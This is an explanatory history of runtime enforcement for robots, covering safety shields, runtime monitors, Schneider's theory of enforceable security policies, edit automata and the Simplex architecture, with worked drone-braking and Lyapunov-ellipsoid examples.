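# Shields and runtime monitors for safe robotics: a history of runtime enforcement

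## What it means to constrain a controller while it runs

Runtime enforcement keeps a machine safe when nobody has proved that the program steering it is safe. A second, simpler program runs alongside the first, checks many times a second what the machine is about to do, and overrides any command that could lead it to break a safety rule. For a robot, the rule is usually physical, such as not hitting anything or not running out of battery in mid-air. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to older work on monitoring running programs in computer science and supervising feedback control software in engineering.

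The plant is the physical system under control, such as a drone or a rover. Its state is a set of numbers that is enough to predict how it will move, given the commands it receives. For a drone flying straight at a wall, the state can be just its distance from the wall and its speed. A controller is a program that reads the state and issues commands to the motors at short, regular intervals.

Proving a controller safe means showing that it never steers the system it controls into harm from any starting state in the intended range. Engineers can often do this for a short formula with a few constants, but often not for the controllers that perform best. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a framework for programming robots, explain that this is partly because robot software relies on third-party components and machine learning, and consists of many processes reacting to events at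 once. Even a controller that has never misbehaved is hard to declare safe, because exhaustive testing is impractical. When they sent a drone round four waypoints under the PX4 autopilot's own controller, which optimises for time, the drone overshot at high speed and its path ran into obstacles. A controller learned from data followed a figure of eight closely on some runs and strayed dangerously on others. Both controllers were usable for most of a mission, so discarding them would sacrifice a good deal of performance to avoid brief periods of unsafe behaviour.

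Checking one command takes much less work than verifying the whole controller. It requires the current state, the command and a model of how the plant moves, but no knowledge of how the controller chose the command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how this helps the Robotarium, a laboratory where users submit code over the internet to control small wheeled robots in an arena. Verifying every user's code beforehand would take the operators far too long, so they treat the code as a black box and adjust its commands during the experiment to prevent collisions.

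A common arrangement, used since the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, has two controllers. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The safe controller is a simpler fallback that usually performs worse but that engineers trust to keep the plant safe. A decision module chooses between them at regular intervals, and the length of each interval is the decision period.

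### Verification, monitoring and enforcement

Verification, monitoring and enforcement are easily confused because all three compare a system with a rule. In verification, which happens before the system is used, an engineer proves, or a program establishes by working through the possible states, that the rule holds in every run the system could produce. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, identifies the weakness of this approach as state explosion, in which checking software in advance becomes exponentially harder as the software grows.

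A runtime monitor checks only the current run of a system. It reads events as they occur and reports whether a rule has been kept or broken, but it does not intervene. A monitor on a drone might log a collision accurately, which would help investigators but would not prevent the collision.

Runtime enforcement adds the power to intervene. Cassar's enforcer sits between the system and its surroundings, where it can suppress an action or insert one of its own before a violation happens. Cassar distinguishes this from runtime adaptation, in which the monitor may let a violation happen and then act to limit the damage or prevent a repeat. Adaptation can be sensible for an overloaded server, but it is a poor policy for a drone because a single violation may destroy it.

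Theorists want an enforcer to be sound and transparent. It is sound if the rule holds whenever the enforcer is in place, and transparent if it leaves a well-behaved system alone, or at least changes nothing that matters. Achieving both is difficult, though soundness alone is easy. For example, an enforcer that keeps every drone on the ground prevents all mid-air collisions, but it also stops drones that would have flown safely.

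Enforcement still requires engineers to verify that the safe controller keeps the plant safe and that the decision module switches to it in time. Hobbs and colleagues argue that this is generally easier than verifying the advanced controller, because the proof can ignore the robot's task, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change the advanced controller. They consider an enforcer a mistake if a simple controller can do the job or if exhaustive verification of the complex one is feasible, because the enforcer then only adds cost and more parts that can fail.

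The rule must be one that an enforcer can apply in time. A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, such as the drone touching a wall. Any run that breaks it does so at a definite moment, and the record up to that moment proves the breach. A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens, such as the drone returning to its charger. No finite record can show that a run has broken it, because the drone might still return later. Anand and colleagues give this as one reason liveness is hard to enforce, and they note that earlier work on enforcing rules over finished controllers dealt mainly with safety. Adding a deadline makes the charger rule a safety property, because if the drone must return within twenty minutes, a record of those twenty minutes shows whether it did. Computer scientists have since proved much more exactly which rules a monitor can enforce.

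### Safe now and safe from now on

A plant can satisfy a safety rule now and still be certain to break it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer brake in time. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024), in *The Safety Filter*, likewise count a drone as already unsafe if it is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

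Enforcement therefore has to keep the plant within the recoverable set, the states from which the safe controller can keep it safe forever, and not just within the states that satisfy the rule now. For example, a vehicle that approaches a wall at speed v and can brake at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so its state is recoverable exactly when the wall is at least that far away. From any recoverable state, the safe controller can keep the plant within the recoverable set, so a check that looks only a short way ahead can guarantee safety for all future time.

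The reachable set contains every state the plant could enter within a given time, under any command its motors allow. A decision module can compute which states are reachable before its next chance to act and check whether they all lie within the recoverable set. If any lie outside it, the safe controller takes over immediately.

Computing the recoverable set takes a few lines of arithmetic for the wall but far more computation for most robots. Hsu and colleagues report that the standard numerical method for finding the largest possible recoverable set, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits it to systems with about six. Engineers therefore often settle for a smaller set that they can compute, but a smaller set can restrict the robot more. In the extreme case, the set contains only states in which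 the robot stands still without touching anything, so the robot stays safe but cannot do any work.

### The braking example

Suppose a drone is flying toward a wall at 5 m/s. Its safe controller can only brake, at 5 m/s², and the decision module checks every 0.1 s. Braking from 5 m/s takes 5²/(2 × 5) = 2.5 m, so the drone is recoverable as long as it is at least 2.5 m from the wall.

Switching at 2.5 m can be too late, because the drone may speed up between checks. Suppose the module runs its check at 2.6 m, where the drone can still stop, and leaves the advanced controller in charge. That controller is unverified, so it may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² until the next check. At that rate, the drone covers 5 × 0.1 + ½ × 5 × 0.1² = 0.525 m in 0.1 s and reaches 5.5 m/s. It is then 2.075 m from the wall but needs 5.5²/10 = 3.025 m to stop. The module switches to full braking, and the drone hits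 the wall at about 3 m/s.

The switch has to leave room for the 0.525 m the drone could travel in the tenth of a second before the next check, plus the 3.025 m it would then need to brake from its higher speed, a total of 3.55 m. If the drone is flying at 5 m/s with more than 3.55 m to go, it will still have room to stop whatever the advanced controller does before the next check, which repeats the test at the new speed. If 3.55 m or less remains, the safe controller takes over. The drone is still safe at that moment and could hold its speed for another metre and stop in time, but the enforcer has to act because by the next check the drone may no longer be able to stop in time.

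Desai and colleagues' decision module looks ahead in the same way, but by two decision periods. Their safe controller also runs only at intervals, and the second period ensures that it runs before the plant leaves the safe region. Under that rule, the drone would have to switch at 4.7 m.

When the strongest acceleration and the strongest braking are both a, and the decision period is T, the switching distance is v²/(2a) + 2vT + aT². The first term is the plain braking distance. The other two are the price of not looking between checks, and they grow quickly:

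| Decision period | Distance covered before the next check | Speed at the next check | Braking distance from that speed | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.05 m | 5.05 m/s | 2.55 m | 2.60 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.525 m | 5.5 m/s | 3.025 m | 3.55 m |
| 0.5 s | 3.125 m | 7.5 m/s | 5.625 m | 8.75 m |
| 1 s | 7.5 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 17.5 m |

Slow checks therefore reduce performance even when the advanced controller behaves perfectly. At 3.55 m from the wall, a module that checks every 0.1 s can leave the advanced controller in charge at speeds up to 5 m/s, while one that checks every 0.5 s has to take over above 1.9 m/s. Desai and colleagues observe more generally that a long decision period widens the zone in which the cautious controller is in charge. Very short periods can also have a drawback, since control may pass back and forth more often.

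The 3.55 m figure is also based on the assumption that the module has no information about the next command except its limits. If the module can read the command before the plant receives it, and the plant will hold that command for the whole period, the module can test that command instead of the worst case. Under a command to keep a steady 5 m/s, the plant travels 0.5 m during the period and then needs 2.5 m to brake. The module can therefore pass that command at any distance down to 3.0 m, but it has to reject full acceleration below 3.55 m. Hobbs and colleagues give an algorithm for this version. It computes the state that the proposed command would produce, passes the command on if that state is recoverable, and otherwise substitutes the safe controller's command.

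The guarantee depends on accurate numbers. Suppose a weak battery cuts the drone's braking from 5 to 4 m/s² and the decision module does not take this into account. In the worst case the drone reaches 5.5 m/s with 3.025 m left, needs 3.78 m to stop, and hits the wall at about 2.5 m/s, even though the module has worked as intended. A position error of half a metre or a late check can also cause a crash. Designers usually deal with this by calculating with the worst braking and the largest error they expect. Assuming braking of 4 m/s² moves the switch out to 4.31 m, so a more robust guarantee also means an earlier intervention. Hsu and colleagues dispute the complaint that such methods promise absolute safety. They argue that a guarantee covers only a specified class of failures in a particular system under specified conditions.

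### Overlapping names

Several research communities developed this scheme, partly independently, and each used its own terms. "Runtime assurance" is the engineering term, common in aviation, for guarding an unproved controller with a monitor and a fallback. "Safety filter" comes from control theory and robotics and is the broadest term, covering any enforcer that passes safe commands and changes or replaces unsafe ones. "Shield" comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with proofs about programs. Strictly, it means an enforcer computed from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, next or eventually.

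Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, note that roboticists also use "runtime shielding" for a safety filter that involves no temporal logic. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of shields for controllers that learn by trial and error, calls shielding a runtime enforcement method. Hobbs and colleagues list other names, including "sandboxing", "active safety" and "emergency braking". Many authors use another term on the list, "baseline controller", for the safe controller, but Hobbs and colleagues found it used for the unproved one too.

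## Which rules a monitor can enforce (1989 to 2012)

The first exact answers about which rules a monitor can enforce came from computer security, where the danger was a program leaking secret files. A common defence was a security kernel, a small component of the operating system. Every request for data has to pass through the kernel, so it is the only part engineers have to verify.

Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether a kernel could also prevent accidents. His informal answer was that it could prevent certain faults of commission, in which the system does something it should not, but not faults of omission, in which it fails to do something it should. A kernel influences other software only by withholding things from it. If every command to a motor has to go through the kernel, the kernel can block a dangerous one whatever the rest of the software does, but it cannot make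 a faulty program send a command it has left out.

Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, restated the two conditions behind this guarantee and applied them to traffic lights. The rule may concern only things the kernel controls, and it must hold after every sequence of operations, including any that faulty software might attempt. A kernel inside the light controller can block a command that would turn two conflicting directions green. It can also enforce timings specific to each junction. If an engineer has specified four seconds of yellow and then two of red before the cross traffic may go, the kernel can reject a change that takes only five seconds. The standard hardware safety unit would allow that change because it requires only 2.6 seconds. But a short circuit can light two greens even when every command was correct. The kernel does not control the wiring, so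 the junction still needs the hardware unit, which checks the signals themselves.

Rules that require an action are harder to enforce than rules that forbid one. Knight and Wika's *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* (1994) lists 42 safety rules for an experimental surgical machine, which steers a small magnet through a patient's brain, and 43 for a research reactor. One surgical rule says that an X-ray source must stay off for 0.2 seconds before it comes on again, and a kernel can enforce that by blocking commands that come too soon. One reactor rule requires the software to adjust a control rod at least once a second, which a kernel cannot enforce by blocking commands.

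### Schneider's proof

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) replaced the informal argument, which depended on the particular operations a kernel provides, with a proof about a whole class of monitors. A monitor in this class checks each step that a program, called the target, is about to take, and halts the target if the step would break the rule. It has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the target will do later or could have done instead. The class includes firewalls and operating-system kernels, but not compilers, because they read the whole program in advance.

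In this proof, a policy can be any yes-or-no judgement on the complete set of runs a target could produce. Because of how the monitor works, it can enforce only policies that meet three conditions.

A monitor observes only one run, so it can enforce a policy only if each run can be checked on its own. Formally, there must be a test p on single runs such that a set of runs Π satisfies the policy exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ in Π. This excludes rules about information flow, such as a rule that a delivery drone's route must not reveal which customer it is serving. Whether a route reveals the customer depends on the routes the drone would have flown for other customers, which the record of a single flight does not contain.

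If a finite run τ fails the test, every continuation of τ must also fail. The monitor cannot allow τ and rely on later steps to correct the violation, because the target might stop at τ.

Finally, if an infinite run fails the test, some finite beginning of it must already fail, because a monitor that needed to see the whole run could never act.

Any run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that fails the test, and every continuation of that beginning fails too. A rule is called a safety property when every violation occurs at a definite point in the run and nothing afterwards can repair it. A monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

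The proof shows that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce all of them, however, and the exceptions include many that a robot has to obey.

### A security automaton at work

Schneider writes enforceable rules as security automata. A security automaton moves between states as the target takes steps. If the automaton has no move for the target's next step, the monitor halts the target.

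One example is a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, so that it cannot leak the contents. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", where it accepts every step. Reading a file takes it to the state "file read", where it accepts everything except a send. A program can send a message, read a file and do some arithmetic without interruption. If it then tries to send again, the automaton has no transition for that step, and the monitor halts the program before the message leaves.

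One of Knight and Wika's rules for the surgical machine has much the same form. Before the machine moves the seed, its software must check that the requested magnet currents will push the seed within five degrees of the intended direction. An automaton for this rule also needs two states. In "unchecked" it accepts anything except a move, so software that skips the check cannot move the seed. A successful check takes it to "checked", where it accepts a move. Either a move or a new request for currents then takes it back to "unchecked".

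Even for rules this simple, the guarantee depends on assumptions. A program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and whoever writes the automaton must count every one as a send. Likewise, every route by which current can reach the magnets must count as a move. The target must also be unable to tamper with the automaton's state or with the reports that reach it. Memory is a smaller concern because, although some safety properties need an automaton with infinitely many states, Schneider expected practical rules to need few. Engineers can also write a separate automaton for each rule and run them side by side, so that the target has to satisfy all the rules.

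### Halting the program does not halt the plant

The assumption that causes the most trouble for robots is that the monitor can stop the target. Schneider shows where it fails with real-time availability, a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The deadline makes this a safety property, but no monitor of this kind can enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the target and the user is still waiting. If the rule counts the target's execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

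Like time, a robot's motion does not stop when a monitor halts the control program. Suppose the drone from the braking example is flying at 5 m/s and is 2.6 m from a wall. If the monitor halts the program and the drone holds its speed, it hits the wall about half a second later. If the motors stop instead, the drone falls, and from a height of 10 m it reaches the ground at about 14 m/s. Halting the program therefore does not ensure that the drone obeys a rule about its motion.

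The rule that the drone must return to its charger within twenty minutes and deadlines for whole missions have the same problem, because a monitor that can only halt the program cannot bring the drone home.

Schneider saw no obstacle to using these monitors in safety-critical systems. That is reasonable for a machine that stops safely when its program halts, such as a slow robot arm whose brakes engage when the power fails. The paper also treats replacing a bad step with an acceptable one as essentially the same as halting. This is fair for an ordinary program, which can always be halted. But a drone in flight cannot safely halt, so its monitor has to replace the bad step and needs a safe controller to hand over to.

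### Monitors that insert and suppress actions

In *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), Bauer, Ligatti and Walker studied monitors that can do more than halt a program. An insertion automaton can add its own actions to the program's, a suppression automaton can drop an action and let the program continue, and an edit automaton can do both.

Their example is a market in which anyone who takes apples must pay for them. This rule is not a safety property, because a customer who takes apples without paying can still pay later. When a program issues the action "take five apples", the edit automaton holds it back. If payment for five comes next, the automaton releases both actions together. If the program does something else, the automaton issues a warning and abandons the transaction, so no apples are taken.

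Whether such powers let a monitor enforce more rules depends on how strictly one defines enforcement. Bauer and colleagues first required the monitor to pass on each action as it came if the program obeyed the rule. They proved that, under this definition, edit automata enforce only safety properties if the program may do anything in any order. The monitor would have to let the apples go at once, because payment might follow, and the program might then stop without paying. With advance knowledge of the program, a monitor can enforce more. For instance, if every run ends with an explicit stop signal, the monitor can wait for the signal and then insert whatever is missing, such as the release of a resource that the program still holds.

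Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), dropped the requirement that a monitor pass actions on immediately. They required only that the output always satisfy the rule and that a valid run eventually come out unchanged. Under this definition, monitors that can only halt a program enforce exactly those safety properties that a computer can check and that a run with no actions satisfies. With the same two provisos, edit automata can enforce a larger class, the infinite renewal properties. For these rules, an endless run is valid exactly when it has infinitely many valid beginnings. The monitor holds actions back until the run so far is valid, releases them all, and starts holding again. It eventually releases every action in a valid endless run, because there is always another valid beginning. If the run is invalid, the monitor releases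 nothing after the last valid beginning.

This class contains every safety property and some liveness properties, such as requiring a program that does anything to eventually perform an audit. It excludes other liveness properties, such as requiring a program to eventually close every resource it opens. The program could open a second resource before closing the first, a third before closing the second, and so on for ever. It eventually closes each one, so the run is valid, but after the first step at least one resource is always open. A monitor that held back the actions until every resource was closed would never release them.

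Robots cannot get most of this gain. While the monitor holds an action back, the program has to carry on as if the action had happened. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible for actions that involve an outside system, such as sending an email and waiting for the reply, and for actions whose effect depends on when they occur. Motor commands usually have both problems. If a monitor withheld a drone's left turn until the controller had issued ten more commands, the controller's sensor readings would show that the drone had not turned, and the drone would be somewhere else by the time the monitor released the turn.

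A robot can use immediate replacement, in which the monitor drops one command and inserts another, as shields would later do. The 2002 result implies that for an unverified controller, which may do anything, replacement cannot enforce any rules beyond safety properties. It can, however, enforce safety properties that halting cannot, including deadlines. For example, a monitor can keep the twenty-minute rule by inserting a command to fly home while there is still time. Replacement also makes monitors harder to combine. Bauer and colleagues point out that one edit automaton may insert an action that breaks another's rule. On a drone, a battery monitor might order a landing where a second monitor forbids it.

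### Actions a monitor can only observe

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues returned to monitors that can only halt the target and extended the theory to account for time. They distinguished controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent, from only-observable actions, such as clock ticks, which it cannot.

One of their example rules bars logins for at least three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule even though it cannot prevent the failure or control the clock, because it can observe the failure, count the ticks and block logins until enough have passed. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request, and no monitor can enforce it. If three ticks have passed since a request without a delivery, the system has not yet broken the rule, so the monitor has to let it continue. A fourth tick without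 a delivery breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot block a tick.

Both rules are safety properties by the usual definition. To tell them apart, Basin and colleagues strengthened the definition by requiring that every run that breaks the rule have a finite beginning that is already beyond repair and ends in a controllable action, meaning one the monitor could have blocked. They proved that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when the rule meets this stronger definition, the run with no actions satisfies the rule, and a computer can decide, for any finite run, whether it is the beginning of a permitted one. The conditions of 2000 could only show that a rule was unenforceable, whereas these also guarantee that a monitor exists for any rule that meets them.

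If a rule is written as a finite automaton, a program can decide whether it is enforceable before anyone builds a monitor, and can construct the monitor if it is. This decision problem is PSPACE-complete, so all known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is harder still for rules with explicit time limits, written in temporal logic. For automata with an unlimited stack of memory, no program can decide in every case whether the rule is enforceable.

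Edit automata had enlarged the class of enforceable rules, but this distinction shrinks it, especially for robots, because the events a monitor can observe but not prevent include gusts of wind, people walking about and the plant's own momentum. A monitor cannot enforce "Never be within a metre of a person", because a person can walk up to a stationary robot. If the robot can detect people reliably, the monitor can enforce "Never start moving while a person is within a metre", because only a command can break that rule.

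A monitor cannot enforce "never touch the wall" directly, because momentum can carry the drone into the wall well after the last command that could have prevented it. The designer has to replace it with a rule about commands. The rule in the braking example, for instance, forbids any command that could take the drone out of the recoverable set before the next check. Applying that rule requires a model of how the physical system moves. The security theorists had no such model, but control engineers had been using them for this purpose since the 1990s.

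## The Simplex architecture (1993 to 2001)

Control engineers came to runtime enforcement through a maintenance problem. Many factories and defence systems depended on old control software that nobody dared to change. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a research department that found a way to raise a factory's yield and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. It needed only small changes to the control programs, but the technician who wrote them had left, and the last attempt to edit them had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager rejected the improvement, and the factory never adopted it.

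The Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, lets engineers replace control software while the plant is running and keeps the plant safe if the replacement is faulty. It grew out of work on feedback control and radar, including a 1993 conference paper by Bodson, Lehoczky and colleagues on reconfiguring a controller after its software fails. Off-the-shelf components keep a system affordable, but they made faulty replacements a more pressing problem. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi point out in *Evolving dependable real-time systems* that vendors drive the upgrades to such components, and that some of the new parts will inevitably have bugs.

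### Voting and the upgrade paradox

The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the same software on several computers and use the output that most of them agreed on. This protects against the failure of one computer but not against a programming mistake, because every copy contains the same mistake.

Voting also hinders upgrades, a problem Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. Suppose three computers vote on each command to a motor. If engineers upgrade one of them, the other two outvote it whenever its command differs from theirs, so the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two, the new software is in control, and a bug in it brings down the system.

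They avoided this problem by no longer requiring the computers to produce the same outputs. Two controllers are analytically redundant if both satisfy the same requirements, even though their outputs differ. For example, an oxygen mask is analytically redundant to an airliner's pressurised cabin, since either will keep the passengers alive. A new controller may then steer the plant differently from the old one, and the other computers evaluate it by how the plant behaves.

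Sha and colleagues divide the plant's states into three classes. Mishap states involve damage or injury. Operational states are the ones the plant needs for its normal work. Every other state is hazardous, meaning that no harm has happened yet but the plant should not be there. The safety margin is the shortest distance between an operational state and a mishap state. A supervisor that acts as soon as the plant leaves the operational states has that margin in which to prevent a mishap.

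As in the braking example, the margin needed depends on the plant's speed, so drawing the boundary of the operational states correctly means finding a recoverable set.

### The safety unit

In a Simplex system, application units are the programs that do the plant's work, including any newly installed controller. If the plant does not come to rest harmlessly when its control fails, engineers add a safety unit, which contains the safe controller. Application units may communicate only with the safety unit and with other application units in the same module. The safety unit handles all other communication and can also handle the commands to the hardware. It can therefore block a dangerous command, as Rushby's kernel could, but it can also use the safe controller to take control of the plant.

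The safety unit can do so only if it gets to run. A faulty application unit might overwrite the safety unit's memory or use so much processor time that the safety unit cannot run on schedule. Sha and colleagues protect the memory by running each module in its own address space. They offer two ways to protect processor time. The operating system can count the cycles each application unit uses and compare the count with what engineers expected, or the safety unit can have a higher priority than every application unit, so that a runaway program cannot delay it. The scheduling method they use normally gives higher priority to tasks that run more often, so raising the safety unit's priority can delay tasks that run more often than it does. Engineers have to include that delay when they check that every task will meet its deadline.

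To perform an upgrade, the system creates the new unit and feeds it live data from the plant. The new unit calculates its commands, which the system monitors but does not use. Once the output settles, the system switches the old unit off and the new one on. Without this trial period, the new controller could start with no record of the plant's recent motion and jolt the plant.

For plants that must also keep running when a computer fails, Sha and colleagues used three computers. One, the leader, controls the plant, and the other two monitor the leader. If a majority vote that the leader has broken the rules about the plant's state, it is removed and one of the other two takes its place. Sha and colleagues state a theorem that if a violation is detectable at time t, the leader is removed by t + 2T, where T is the longest sampling period of the three computers. The computers need not be synchronized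 or sample at the same rate.

The theorem limits the delay but does not guarantee that the plant can withstand it. If the slowest computer samples every 0.1 s, a drone flying at a steady 5 m/s can travel a metre before the faulty leader is removed, and the rules must allow for that distance.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated the single-computer version on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps it balanced. They invited spectators to rewrite the control software while it was running and to insert any bugs they liked. The group says these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. A three-computer version also tolerated hardware faults, errors in system software and sabotage by someone with full administrator rights, provided the problems were confined to one computer. Sha and colleagues don't report how many attempts were made, so the demonstration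 is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, although spectators trying to topple the pole are a harder test than a list of bugs chosen by the designers.

### Simplicity against diversity

Many engineers thought that software would be more reliable if separate teams wrote several versions of it and the versions voted, because different teams would be unlikely to make the same mistake. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) asked whether this was a sensible use of a limited budget.

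*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own, gives the argument in three postulates. More complex software has more bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the early ones, and every budget is finite. A simple formula that fits the first two is

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where R is the probability that the software runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. If three teams share the budget, each version gets a third of the effort and works with probability r = e^(−3kCt/E). At least two of the three work with probability 3r² − 2r³, as long as their failures are independent.

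The table shows the resulting chances of failure. The last column is for a simple core with a tenth of the complexity and half the budget. These proportions are only illustrative.

| kCt/E for the full program | One version | Three versions voting | Simple core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 87% | 9.5% |

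*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a blog post, summarises Sha's conclusion as being that one well-built version is almost always better than three that vote. The formula supports this for software that fails fairly often, but three independent versions do better when kCt/E is below about 0.045, as it should be for software in safety-critical machines. In that range, the case against voting depends on correlated faults, and the post notes that even a small probability of these greatly reduces the benefit of voting. In the top row, each of the three versions fails on about 3% of missions. If a third of those failures hit all three versions at once, the vote would fail on about 1.1% of missions, slightly more often than the single version.

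Sha's alternative was to separate what the system must do from what its users would like it to do. In a car with power steering, the driver must be able to steer even when the power fails, and a mechanical linkage is enough for that. The more complicated equipment adds comfort by making the wheel easier to turn. The simple core in the table does well because it has so little to do, but it must include the decision module, since even a perfect fallback is useless if nothing switches to it. The table illustrates the reasoning but cannot predict how often a particular program will fail, because its formula is assumed, not measured.

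The lecture slides apply the same idea to a student called Joe, who has to write a sorting program. Joe can reliably write bubble sort, which takes time proportional to n² for n items. Quicksort takes time proportional to n log n, but Joe has only a 50% chance of getting it right. A correct program earns an A if it is fast and a B if it is slow, and an incorrect program earns an F. If the program runs quicksort first, checks the result and uses bubble sort when the check fails, Joe is sure to get at least a B.

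The check must cover the list's contents as well as its order, because a program could lose half the items and still return an ordered list. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha makes the fast program work through a small verified component that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. The component then checks the order in a single pass. A timer handles the case where the program never finishes. With these safeguards, the output is correct whatever the fast program does, and it would be correct even if a person did the sorting.

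A controller's commands are harder to check than a sorted list. There may be no way to tell whether a command is right, and a moving machine can't undo a command it has already carried out. Sha therefore accepts a command as long as the safe controller could still recover from the state it would produce. Hobbs and colleagues' later algorithm uses the same test.

### An ellipsoid as the recoverable set

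To apply that rule, a computer needs a description of the recoverable set that it can check quickly. For a linear plant, one whose state changes in proportion to its current state and the command, engineers can use an ellipsoid.

Let x be the list of state variables, measured from the state in which the plant should settle, and u the command. The plant moves according to ẋ = Ax + Bu, where ẋ is the rate of change of x and A and B are constant matrices. The safe controller sets u = Kx, where K is also a constant matrix. The engineer then looks for a symmetric matrix P that defines a function V(x) = xᵀPx, a weighted sum of the squares and products of the state variables. Away from the target, V must be positive and must always fall while the safe controller is in charge. Such a V is called a Lyapunov function. Under the safe controller, a plant that starts with V ≤ 1 can never reach a state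 with V > 1. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, and if the whole ellipsoid satisfies the safety rule and stays within the motors' limits, every state in it is recoverable.

Many ellipsoids meet these conditions, and a larger one leaves the advanced controller more room. The conditions multiply P and K together, which makes it hard to search for them directly, but substituting Q = P⁻¹ and Z = KQ removes this difficulty. V then falls everywhere except at the target if the matrix AQ + QAᵀ + BZ + ZᵀBᵀ is negative definite, and the ellipsoid stays within a limit of the form aᵀx ≤ 1 if aᵀQa ≤ 1. Limits on the motors lead to a similar condition. These are linear matrix inequalities, conditions on matrices whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns. Standard programs can efficiently find the Q with the largest determinant, which gives the largest ellipsoid by volume, so one calculation produces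 both the safe controller and its recoverable set.

A small example can be worked by hand. A drone has to stay within 2 m of a hover point between two walls, and its motors can accelerate it at up to 5 m/s² in either direction. Let x now be its distance from the hover point in metres and v its speed away from that point. The safe controller commands an acceleration of −x − v. Choose

V = 0.3x² + 0.2xv + 0.2v².

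Under the safe controller, V changes at a rate of −0.2x² − 0.2v², so it falls until the drone is at rest at the hover point. The ellipse V ≤ 1 extends exactly 2 m to either side of that point, and inside it the safe controller never commands an acceleration of more than about 2.5 m/s².

Suppose the drone is 1 m from the hover point and moving outward at 1 m/s, so V = 0.7, and the decision module checks every 0.1 s. If the advanced controller commands a steady speed, V will be 0.78 at the next check, and the module passes the command. If the controller commands full acceleration outward, the drone will be at 1.125 m and moving at 1.5 m/s, which gives V = 1.17. The module rejects that command and switches to the safe controller while the drone is still inside the ellipse.

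The ellipse excludes many recoverable states. At the hover point it allows speeds up to 2.24 m/s, but a drone braking at 5 m/s² could stop within 2 m from 4.47 m/s. Better-chosen gains would close only part of that gap, because the true recoverable set has corners that an ellipse cannot fill. Later researchers computed the boundary automatically to include more of the excluded states.

In a case study at the Software Engineering Institute, Seto, Ferreira and Marz (2000) applied the method to the automatic landing of an F-16. They used linear matrix inequalities to develop the safe controller. A landing suits the method because the aircraft follows a planned descent, and a linear model can describe small departures from it in speed, pitch and height.

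The proof for an ellipsoid computed this way covers every starting state inside it, which no number of test flights could do. But the proof applies to the linear model, which becomes inaccurate far from the planned descent. Heidlauf et al. (2018), in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers*, later published simulations of the F-16 in three-dimensional flight that check safety rules at every time step. These simulations can include behaviour that a linear model leaves out, but each run tests only one flight.

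### What the original design required

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, took Simplex beyond pendulums and aircraft by applying it to a machine that deposits thin films on semiconductors. Every application needed a controller that had been proved safe and a set of states in which the proof held. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, still describe identifying that set as a key step in deciding when to switch controllers.

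When engineers upgrade a system, they can often use the old controller as a fallback. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, but its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft was supposed to stay within the conditions that the secondary controller could handle. Engineers trusted that controller largely because of its service record. A new kind of robot has no earlier controller to reuse, so its designers have to build a fallback and prove it themselves.

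Proving that the fallback stabilises the plant does not limit how long it may take. In the hovering example, V always decreases, but the method sets no deadline for the drone to return near the hover point. Adhikary and Dey (2026) observe in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing ways of designing the fallback set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

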